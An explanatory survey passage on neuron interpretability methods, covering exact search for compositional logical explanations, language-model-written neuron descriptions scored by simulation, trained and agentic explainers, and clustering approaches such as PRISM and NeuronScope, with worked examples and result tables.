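To see whether the network uses the weaker activations, La Rosa and colleagues masked one range at a time and counted how many predictions changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking the top 0.5% of activations, which the original method explains, changed 12.9%. This agrees with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that weaker activations also affect the output. The lowest range had almost as much influence as the others, although its formulas are nearly always generic.

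### Guaranteeing the best formula

Beam search can drop a concept it would have needed later, as in the example with A, B and C. For years, nobody knew how often this happened, because finding the best formula seemed to require scoring every possible formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes an algorithm that finds the best formula without scoring them all.

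The algorithm works with limits on what a partial formula can become. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 places, and a partial formula covers 20 of them along with 200 silent places. One more concept can be added, and no concept in the dataset covers more than 40 active places. There are two cases:

- With OR, the formula can gain at most 40 active places and cannot lose any silent ones. Its IoU is at most (20 + 40)/(100 + 200) = 0.20.
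- With AND or AND NOT, the formula cannot gain active places. At best it loses all of its silent ones, for an IoU of 20/100 = 0.20.

If the algorithm has already found a formula that scores 0.25, it can discard this partial formula and every formula that could be built from it. It always continues with the partial formula that has the highest limit, and it stops when no remaining limit exceeds the best score found. Since a limit is never lower than the true score, the algorithm cannot discard the best formula.

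The method makes the limits tight enough to be useful by separating places with exactly one label from places with several. At a place with one label, the effect of each operator is known in advance: OR keeps the place, AND with a different concept always removes it, and AND NOT with a different concept always keeps it. The method therefore needs estimates only for places with several labels.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with those of a beam search that keeps five formulas, for formulas of up to three concepts. They used Broden, in which labels often overlap, and three image networks trained to recognise scenes:

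| Network | Neurons for which beam search missed the best formula | Mean IoU of these neurons, beam search | Mean IoU of these neurons, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The percentages include some ties, where both formulas have the same IoU but connect their concepts differently. Without these ties, beam search scored lower than the best formula for about 7%, 23% and 28% of neurons. The gains in IoU are small, so earlier conclusions based on average scores should still hold, but the formulas can change a good deal.

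For example, beam search missed the best formula for neuron 30 in ResNet-18. It returned "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.088, while the best formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", has an IoU of 0.100. The best formula has the form "(A AND C) OR B", which beam search tends to miss. Mu and Andreas had found the same three concepts as the beam search and interpreted the neuron as a porch detector. Their formula with up to ten concepts had an IoU of 0.089, so a longer formula did not make up for the concepts that the search had dropped.

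Ties also matter, because formulas with the same score can imply different things about a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no images of ball pits in dining rooms to support that. The new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but applies the exception only to flowers, where the dataset has images to test it.

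The highest-scoring formula is not always the most sensible one. For neuron 41, the algorithm chose "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with an IoU of 0.0691, over "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", which is easier to interpret and scored 0.0687. A slightly different set of images could easily reverse a difference that small. For neuron 39, "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool" scored 0.047 and "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow" scored 0.044. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that when very different formulas have similar scores, the neuron may encode more than a short formula can express, and that one option is to report all formulas close to the best. This would also help readers judge how much confidence to place in any one formula.

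The guarantee requires much more computing time than a fast beam search. On Broden, the exact algorithm took 5,768 seconds (about 96 minutes) per ResNet-18 neuron. The original beam search took 5,929 seconds, but the faster versions took only 102 to 123. Processing the 512 neurons of one layer one after another would take about 34 days with the exact algorithm and less than a day with a fast beam search. On a dataset with 847 concepts that never overlap, the exact algorithm needed only 91 seconds per neuron, but it would be slow on data in which almost every input has several labels, such as the sentence pairs in the inference experiment. The time also grows exponentially with the maximum length of the formula and rises when no formula fits well. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore recommend running beam search first and using the exact algorithm only for neurons that turn out to be interpretable.

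The result is also the best only among the formulas that the algorithm considers. It makes three assumptions:

- Each concept appears at most once in a formula.
- Formulas grow by one concept at a time, from left to right.
- No operator can make a formula true at a place where none of its concepts is present.

The second assumption excludes some natural explanations. A neuron that responds to white cats and black dogs would need the formula "(cat AND white) OR (dog AND black)", and no chain that adds one concept at a time is equivalent to it. Beam search has the same restriction. This may be a serious restriction for polysemantic neurons, since each of their concepts could need its own condition.

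### Limits of logical formulas

Like single labels, formulas can only use concepts that somebody has labelled. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reduces this problem by having a segmentation model produce the labels. The user lists any concepts of interest, and the model assigns each pixel of an image to one of them, which gives a mask for each concept. The search for a formula then proceeds as before. If the result looks wrong, the user can add concepts to the list and repeat the process.

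In one case, a neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but the label set contained neither, and the search returned "trade name". After the missing concepts were added, the formula included them and its IoU rose. Mu and Andreas's results support this correction. Their version of the labels contained "shop window", which was the best single label for the neuron with the same number in the same type of network. In general, though, a higher IoU after adding concepts is weak evidence, because a search with more concepts to choose from will usually find a better match.

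For ResNet-18, the segmentation model's masks worked about as well as human labels. For the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. But the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their labels. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others come from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

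The approach is most useful where no suitable labels exist. For a network trained to recognise species of birds, the alternative was a borrowed dataset of labelled scenes. Some neurons matched "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, although neither appears in the bird images. Both scores are far above the usual threshold of 0.04, so a high IoU on the wrong dataset can be misleading. In a study, 100 participants rated how relevant the concepts were to the network's task on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations based on the borrowed labels averaged 1.51, and those based on a list of bird concepts averaged 4.30. Someone still has to think of the right concepts, and current segmentation models have trouble with visual patterns that have no everyday name.

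Even good labels leave most of a neuron's activity unexplained. For the top 0.5% of activations in ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues found that formulas of three concepts had a mean IoU of 0.08. On average, the formulas covered only 15% of the area where the neuron was active (recall), and the neuron was active on 18% of the area they covered (precision). Single labels had nearly the same recall, 14%.

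The small masks explain some of the low precision but not the low recall, because they don't prevent a formula from covering the active places. Part of the gap may come from the activation maps, which are much coarser than the labels and spill over the edges of objects. Mu and Andreas also mention noise and concepts missing from the labels.

Making the formula longer does not reliably help. La Rosa and colleagues note that adding concepts can raise the IoU artificially. The search chooses each addition because it improves the score on the same data, so some additions will fit chance patterns in that data. For neuron 24, going from three concepts to ten raises the IoU only from 0.058 to 0.060 and gives the reader seven more terms to interpret. The added terms include "microwave" twice and exclude poolrooms, wet bars and indoor churches.

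The most serious problem for polysemantic neurons is that OR can either join unrelated concepts or spell out one concept that has no suitable label, and the formula doesn't show which. The formulas for neurons 21 and 32 both contain "OR" and "fire station". Mu and Andreas judged neuron 21 (bookcases and fire stations) to be polysemantic, but concluded that neuron 32 (fire stations, bullrings and boxing rings) detects red things.

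Neuron 32 is an especially awkward case because "red" was its best single label, yet the longer formula replaced it with a list of places that often contain red objects. The list has a higher IoU because red also appears in many image regions where the neuron is inactive, but "red" is the better explanation. Testing the neuron on new inputs could show which explanation is right, as with vertical rails. A neuron for red things should be active on a red car in an ordinary street and inactive on a boxing ring with no red in it.

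## Having a language model describe a neuron and score the description

A language model can describe a neuron without a labelled dataset, using any concept it has words for. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations. They could not compute an IoU directly because a description in ordinary words comes with no mask to compare with the neuron's.

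### Explain, simulate, score

The method needs a subject model, here GPT-2 XL, and a larger model to act as explainer and simulator, here GPT-4. It treats each neuron as follows:

1. Run the subject model on a large sample of its training text and record the neuron's activation on every token. The sample contained 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.
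2. Select the excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations.
3. Show the explainer these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The explainer writes a short description, such as "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities".
4. Give the simulator the description and some other excerpts, without the activations. The simulator predicts the activation on each token.
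5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

Lee and colleagues report that the explainer saw the top five excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a summary in *Automated Interpretability*, report 50,000 texts and the top 20 excerpts. Twenty excerpts would be more likely to include a polysemantic neuron's weaker concepts.

In step 4, the simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 10 a probability of 70% and 0 a probability of 30%, the prediction is 7. A vague description therefore tends to produce predictions near the middle of the scale.

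The score in step 5 is the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all test tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions and activations have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes right. Bills and colleagues used this correlation as a less compute-intensive substitute for a test that puts the simulated activations back into the model.

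The score depends heavily on which texts are used for testing. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random texts may contain no high activations. Top-and-random sampling combines the texts that activate the neuron most with texts drawn at random. Huang and colleagues, who later audited the descriptions, report that each score came from ten texts, five of each kind. The top texts test whether the simulator predicts high activations in the right places. A description that is too broad scores worse on the random texts, because it leads the simulator to predict activations where the neuron is inactive.

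### What a high score can hide

Suppose a neuron responds to words about snow and, slightly less strongly, to words about dogs. On the eight words of "Snow covered the dog and the garden wall", its activations are 10, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the description mentions only snow, the simulator predicts 10 for the first word and 0 for the rest. The averages are 2.25 and 1.25, and the formula gives

r = 77.5 / √(123.5 × 87.5) ≈ 0.75

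Other descriptions of the same neuron would score as follows, if the simulator predicts 10 for every word that fits:

| Description | Predicted activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| snow | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| dogs | 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.55 |
| snow and dogs | 10, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.99 |
| snow, dogs and gardens | 10, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0.74 |

Leaving out dogs lowers the score about as much as wrongly adding gardens, so a score near 0.75 doesn't show which kind of mistake a description contains. Omitting a concept also lowers the score less if that concept activates the neuron more weakly. If the neuron's activation on "dog" were 6 instead of 8, the description "snow" would score 0.84, although it covers only one of the two words that activate the neuron.

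If no test text mentions a dog, the real activations are 10 followed by zeros, the predictions match them exactly, and "snow" scores 1. Top-and-random sampling can easily produce this result, because texts about snow can fill all five top places, and five random texts will probably miss a concept rare in the corpus.

A description that is too broad can go undetected in the same way. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong to include "2001", but only a test text containing "2001" can reveal the error. If a share p of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one text in 10,000 contains it, this chance is about 0.05%, so the description would almost certainly get a perfect score.

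### Scores for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400 neurons each) and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported an average score of 0.151 in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which it took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top texts. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700, or roughly one neuron in 180. OpenAI gave only a lower bound, so the two counts are compatible, but neither source explains the difference.

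Scores fell from early to later layers, and Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are mostly in early layers. Scores also fell sharply for larger subject models. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, which would account for both trends.

A low score may mean that no short description fits the neuron, that the explainer failed to find one, or that the simulator misapplied a good description. To test the explainer separately, the team built 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that each have a known correct description. They also varied the sizes of the explainer and the simulator. Descriptions improved slowly as the explainer got larger, and even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Larger simulators made better predictions but also fell short of human performance.

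Bills and colleagues also compared the descriptions with a lookup table, which predicts the neuron's average activation for each token. This baseline is useful because it can score well while ignoring context. It would do well on a GPT-2 neuron that detects the word "bank" in every sense, but poorly on a neuron like the one in Pythia that is active on "return" only in Go code, because it predicts the same value for every "return". Comparisons with token baselines led the team to many neurons with less trivial roles, including some for similes.

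When a model writes descriptions for another model, the descriptions could carry information in a form that people can't read. The simulator would then predict well from a description that explains nothing to a person. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, which is evidence against this. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete, because a rater who sees only a neuron's top texts can't notice a concept that is missing from those texts.

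OpenAI listed several limitations of its method. It had asked for short descriptions, but a highly polysemantic neuron may not have an accurate one, and neither may a neuron for a single concept that people have no word for. *NeuronScope* similarly argues that forcing a single description produces vague generalisations. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions "could do very poorly" on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation without the mechanism behind it. The descriptions also don't cover a neuron's effect on the output. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops would get the same description and score whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps the model count sentences.

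### Revising descriptions with counterexamples

OpenAI's team noticed that many descriptions were too broad. One remedy was to ask GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measure the neuron's activations on them, and revise the description to fit. The team reports that this raised scores.

Revision can correct errors that top-and-random sampling misses. For the neuron that is active only on "2000", GPT-4 could write a sentence containing "2001", find that the neuron does not activate on it, and remove "2001" from the description. This works even if "2001" is very rare in the corpus, because GPT-4 writes the test sentence itself.

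Counterexamples are better at narrowing a description than at finding a concept it leaves out. If the description of the snow-and-dog neuron mentions only snow, every new sentence about snow will confirm it. To discover the other concept, GPT-4 would have to write about something outside the description and happen to choose dogs.

### Simpler prompts

The original prompt listed every token with its activation, including the zeros. This took four times as many tokens as the text itself and made the text difficult to follow. Lee and colleagues tested simpler formats. "Highlight" puts brackets around the most active tokens in the normal text, and "Summary" lists those tokens after the text. Two other formats combine these, and one of the two also includes activation values.

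For neurons drawn at random from every layer, the average simulation scores were:

| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score with GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score with GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

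With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model weaker than GPT-4, the summary prompt raised the average score by about 30%. With GPT-4, no format was significantly better than another. Five of the authors also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The summary prompt raised the average rating from 3.49 to 4.31 with GPT-3.5, but only from 4.37 to 4.40 with GPT-4. For a capable explainer, the main benefit of a simpler prompt is that it costs less than half as much.

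In May 2025, Neuronpedia modified its version of the OpenAI prompt to show the explainer the output tokens that the unit promotes most. The modified prompt also includes instructions to be concise and leave out empty openings such as "phrases related to".

### Trained explainers

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, made larger changes. They described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 chat model from Meta. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each has two descriptions, one for each sign.

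Their most effective change was to write many descriptions and keep the one that scored highest. For one neuron, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08, an average of 0.25. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the others suggested technical terms, capital letters or stability. The benefit of extra attempts shrinks quickly, however, and seemed to be smaller with prompts that made the attempts less varied. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, as did giving it more solved examples.

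Scoring dozens of descriptions per neuron with a large simulator takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI, a research group, reduces this with a simpler test called detection, in which a model judges whole texts instead of single tokens. Choi and colleagues kept the simulation but used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to predict activations directly from a description and a text. They trained it first with randomly chosen descriptions and then with the best ones.

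They trained the explainer in a similar way. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in each direction, and the team used the simulator to pick the best. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to produce that description from the neuron's top texts. The untrained model would need about 150 attempts to match the trained one's results with 50. For the full set of neurons, they sampled 25 descriptions from the trained explainer and kept the best. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

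On 100 random neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The expert was one of the authors and could revise each description after seeing its score. In 2023, GPT-4's descriptions had been worse than human ones. The comparison is weakened by the simulator's training on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring, so Choi and colleagues repeated it with a larger simulator that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated method also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three.

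The scores of 0.151 and 0.61 can't be compared directly to measure the improvement, because the subject models, texts and simulators all differ. Choi and colleagues also tested on 20 top texts and five random ones, which gave the top texts more weight. Their scores were above 0.151 even with the old prompt format. The score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 with the untrained simulator, so the choice of simulator alone can make a large difference.

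Their results also qualify the trends in GPT-2 XL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is roughly five times larger, but its neurons scored higher. Its average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, so scores do not decline steadily with depth in every model.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that training the simulator brings back the risk of unreadable descriptions, because the simulator could learn patterns that people would not see in the words. Their descriptions also cover only the top texts. They found neurons labeled "bible" that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible, and suggest that superposition may be responsible.

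The same procedure can also be used on neurons that respond to both images and text. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They showed the explainer, GPT-4o, each image with the active regions more transparent than the rest. They simulated a description such as "concept related to lamps" by having a segmentation model mark the lamps in a new image, then predicting an activation of 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it. Some neurons responded to the same concept in images and text, such as doughnuts in a picture and the word in its caption, so they are not polysemantic in the usual sense.

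### Agents that test their own descriptions

In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that studies image networks and decides which experiment to run next instead of following a fixed sequence. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a model that can read images receives a set of tools and a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to. It can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones and record the results for later steps. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, the agent could remove the grass from an image and measure the activation again.

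Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's descriptions with those written by people and by MILAN, an earlier method that writes a description in one step. For each description, a language model wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. Another instance of the model then chose, for each description, the seven prompts out of all 42 from the three methods that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. If a description is good, the neuron's activations are high on images from the first set of prompts and low on images from the second. For artificial neurons with known correct descriptions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people.

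*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for language models that works on several hypotheses at once. The agent starts with ten texts that strongly activate a sparse-autoencoder feature and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature and measures the actual activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or runs another test. If it accepts several explanations that don't overlap, the final description includes all of them.

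Testing led SAGE to narrow Neuronpedia's description of one feature from English negative contractions with "n't" to "can't", because the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't". SAGE also confirmed that a feature described as being about locks in multithreaded code responds to such code in several programming languages but not to mentions of a lock on a door.

Han and colleagues used two measures. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score, computed on texts with high, medium and low activations. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that push the feature above half of its highest activation in the ten top texts. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for both methods. Averaged over four layers of each subject model, the results were:

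| Subject model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Across all three models, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71, though the test covered only 120 features, ten per layer. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's descriptions had a predictive accuracy of 0.65 but a generative accuracy of 0.09. The contractions example suggests how this can happen. In texts that activate the feature, most of the contractions may well be "can't", so a simulator looking for "n't" predicts well. But someone writing new sentences with negative contractions will also use "don't" and "won't", which fail to activate the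 feature.

Han and colleagues call generative accuracy a test of causal validity. It shows that certain inputs cause the feature to activate, but not that the feature affects what the model does next.

In 2023, Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues had already proposed a method, SASC, that scores a description by writing new text from it. SASC summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most, then has a model write text to fit the summary. The score is how much higher the unit's average activation is on this text than on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. Atkinson and Feucht report that SASC recovered 88% of the correct descriptions for artificial units, and about 67% with a restricted set of phrases or added noise.

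Newer agents also test descriptions on inputs that should not activate the unit. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar texts that should not. It ranks competing descriptions on seven measures and revises them for up to four rounds. If descriptions with different meanings do about equally well at the end, the agent reports them all and marks the feature as polysemantic. For one feature, it could not choose between a description about code and equations and one about medical research terms.

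They report that a revised description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original competed with four revised descriptions, one from each round. If all five were equally good and the ranking depended on chance, a revised one would win 80% of the time. The win rates therefore don't show that revision helps on average, though individual cases are convincing. For example, one original description mentioned only technology and troubleshooting, and the revised ones added that the feature responds to informal French.

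*From Input to Output* (September 2026) compares its own agent with SAGE on 100 features. Its input score combines the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature with the share of closely related texts outside the description that leave it inactive. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, so it is low if either is low. Shares of 1 and 0.5, for example, give a score of 0.67. The agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, and used slightly fewer tokens.

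The agent's first drafts already scored 82.1%, so revision after testing accounts for 9.3 percentage points of this gain. The agent also has an advantage on the input score because it sees that score as it works and revises until the description passes. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0% on a smaller set of 25 features with no budget limit, but it used about 17 times as many tokens.

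Token use still limits where agents are practical. The agent in *From Input to Output* uses about 758,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, writing one description for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take almost 350 billion tokens, about seven times what Transluce used to write two per neuron. An agent makes more sense for a few units that someone wants to understand in detail.

### Training an explainer on real activations

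If an explainer can learn from earlier experiments, there is less need to run new ones for every unit. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer this way. The explainers above read texts that activate the feature. This one instead receives the feature's direction in the subject model's activation space, which the researchers add to the explainer's own activations at a placeholder word in the prompt. The explainer is a version of the subject model, so their activation spaces have the same number of dimensions.

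Training has three stages:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's existing descriptions, which teaches it the task and the format.
2. It writes several descriptions for each of a new set of features. Another model writes texts to fit each description, and the highest activation on any of these texts becomes the description's score. The explainer then learns to prefer the best description to a plausible one with a clearly lower score.
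3. The improved explainer writes new descriptions, and the second stage repeats with these.

The descriptions of one Llama feature show the effect. After the first stage, the description was about naval ships and their specifications, and none of the texts written from it activated the feature enough to count as a success. After the second stage, the description mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of its texts succeeded. The final description added the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of its texts succeeded.

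He and colleagues compared generative accuracy in two layers of each of three models. Neuronpedia's default descriptions come from GPT-4o mini, but it also offers descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the better of those two results:

| Subject model and layer | Default description | Better of GPT-5 and Claude | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier results | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
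| Gemma 2 9B, other layer | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier results | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other layer | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, earlier results | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, other layer | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

SAEExplainer improved on the default descriptions by 10 to 27 percentage points, although it had learned the task from descriptions of that kind. It beat the stronger models by 3 to 9 points, so a more capable explainer with no special training also achieves much of the gain over the default. Even for the best result in the table, more than 40% of the texts written from a description failed to activate the feature strongly.

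SAEExplainer's descriptions are also more distinct from one another. He et al. looked for collisions, where features with very different directions have very similar descriptions. The collision rate was 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 3.7% with SAEExplainer's. Vague phrases like "technical terms related to web development" fit many features, so fewer collisions suggest that SAEExplainer's descriptions are more specific.

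The training score is the highest activation on any of the texts, so a description of a polysemantic unit can score well by covering only one of its concepts. A description of the snow-and-dog neuron would get the full score for snow alone. Adding dogs would not raise the score and could lower it, because if some of the texts were about dogs, there would be fewer chances to find the strongest response to snow. Training on this score therefore favours a precise description of a unit's strongest trigger over a complete description of everything that activates it.

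## Giving a neuron several descriptions, or describing a different unit

When one description cannot cover everything a neuron responds to, researchers can write several, much as a logical formula joins several labels with OR. They then have to decide how many to write and which one applies to a new input. Alternatively, they can look for a different unit, such as a direction in the layer's activation space, that responds to fewer concepts. A single description may then be enough, but they have to show that the model uses that unit in its computation.

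### Grouping the texts that activate a neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that sorts a neuron's texts into groups before describing them. PRISM has four steps:

1. Run the subject model on 512-token excerpts of web text and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of excerpts, take 1,000 at evenly spaced ranks.
2. Convert each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Sort the embeddings into five clusters with k-means.
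3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the 20 excerpts in each cluster with the highest average activation, with brackets around the most active tokens. Gemini writes one description per cluster.
4. Embed the five descriptions and average the similarity of every pair. A low average suggests that the neuron is polysemantic.

For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

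To score a description, the PRISM team had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then compared the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 control texts. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a text written from the description activates the neuron more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. AUC barely penalises a description for leaving a concept out. The team tested about 60 neurons or sparse-autoencoder features per model. The single descriptions came from OpenAI for GPT-2 XL and from a 2025 method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models:

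| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

In most of these tests, PRISM's average description scored no better than a single description. PRISM's advantage comes from taking the best of five, which raises the score even for useless descriptions. When the team gave GPT-2 XL neurons the descriptions of other neurons, the average AUC was 0.52, but the best of five was 0.65. Descriptions of randomly grouped sentences averaged 0.54, with a best of five of 0.68. The real descriptions clearly beat both controls, so they contain information about the neurons. But a fair comparison would also give the single-description method five attempts, since Choi and colleagues found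 that extra attempts help there too.

Neither column for PRISM measures whether the five descriptions together include every concept the neuron responds to. The best-of-five score can be high even when the other four descriptions are wrong, and the average can be high when all five describe the same concept and miss another.

The low scores for features also need caution, because the paper's definition of AUC counts a tie as a failure. Features are often exactly zero, and a feature that is zero on both texts would lower the score, which may be why one average is below 0.5.

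### What five clusters can show

Because PRISM always makes five clusters, the number of clusters says nothing about the number of concepts. That information has to come from the similarity of the descriptions. Suppose two descriptions of the same concept have a similarity of 0.9, and two descriptions of different concepts have a similarity of 0.3. Five descriptions form ten pairs, so the average depends on how the clusters divide among the concepts:

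| Concepts | Clusters for each concept | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 3, 1 and 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 each | 0.30 |

The average separates one concept from five, but it does not give the number of concepts. Two concepts with a similarity of only 0.1, divided into three clusters and two, also give an average of 0.42, the same as three concepts in the table. If a neuron responds to eight concepts, at least two of them must share one of the five clusters. Some of PRISM's descriptions of a single cluster do list several things, such as "Food, tools/devices, and cosmetics/accessories". The team leaves other numbers of clusters to future work.

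The clusters may also follow the topic of the excerpts instead of what activates the neuron. A neuron that detects the word "bank" could have one cluster about finance and another about rivers. The labelling step can correct this. For a neuron that responds to units of time, Gemini mentioned units of time in its labels for almost every cluster. But the team noticed that Gemini tends to add context that a human annotator leaves out, which can make one concept look like several.

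One author labelled the clusters of six units without seeing Gemini's descriptions and rated how polysemantic each unit seemed. The ratings correlated highly with the similarity scores, though six units and one rater are not much evidence. In another check, descriptions in real sets were usually more similar to each other than those in random sets, except in Llama, where the similarity was often about the same. The paper suggests that Llama's neurons respond to more diverse concepts. The descriptions may instead have been inaccurate, since their average AUC was only 0.52, and five inaccurate descriptions would also look unrelated.

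Weaker concepts are more likely to appear in 1,000 excerpts than in 20, but the excerpts still come from the top 1%. When the team sampled from the lowest quarter of activations in GPT-2 XL instead, the best-of-five score fell to 0.69, almost the same as for randomly grouped sentences.

### Splitting a draft description into parts

*NeuronScope*, from January 2026, groups descriptions instead of texts. GPT-4o first drafts broad descriptions from a neuron's most activating excerpts, following instructions to favour including every plausible concept. It then splits the drafts into separate conditions of the form "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar conditions, without a preset number of groups, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes its description. Finally, GPT-4o revises each description for up to five rounds. In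 each round it proposes eight versions, and the method keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

The results below are averages over four layers of each subject model:

| Subject model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

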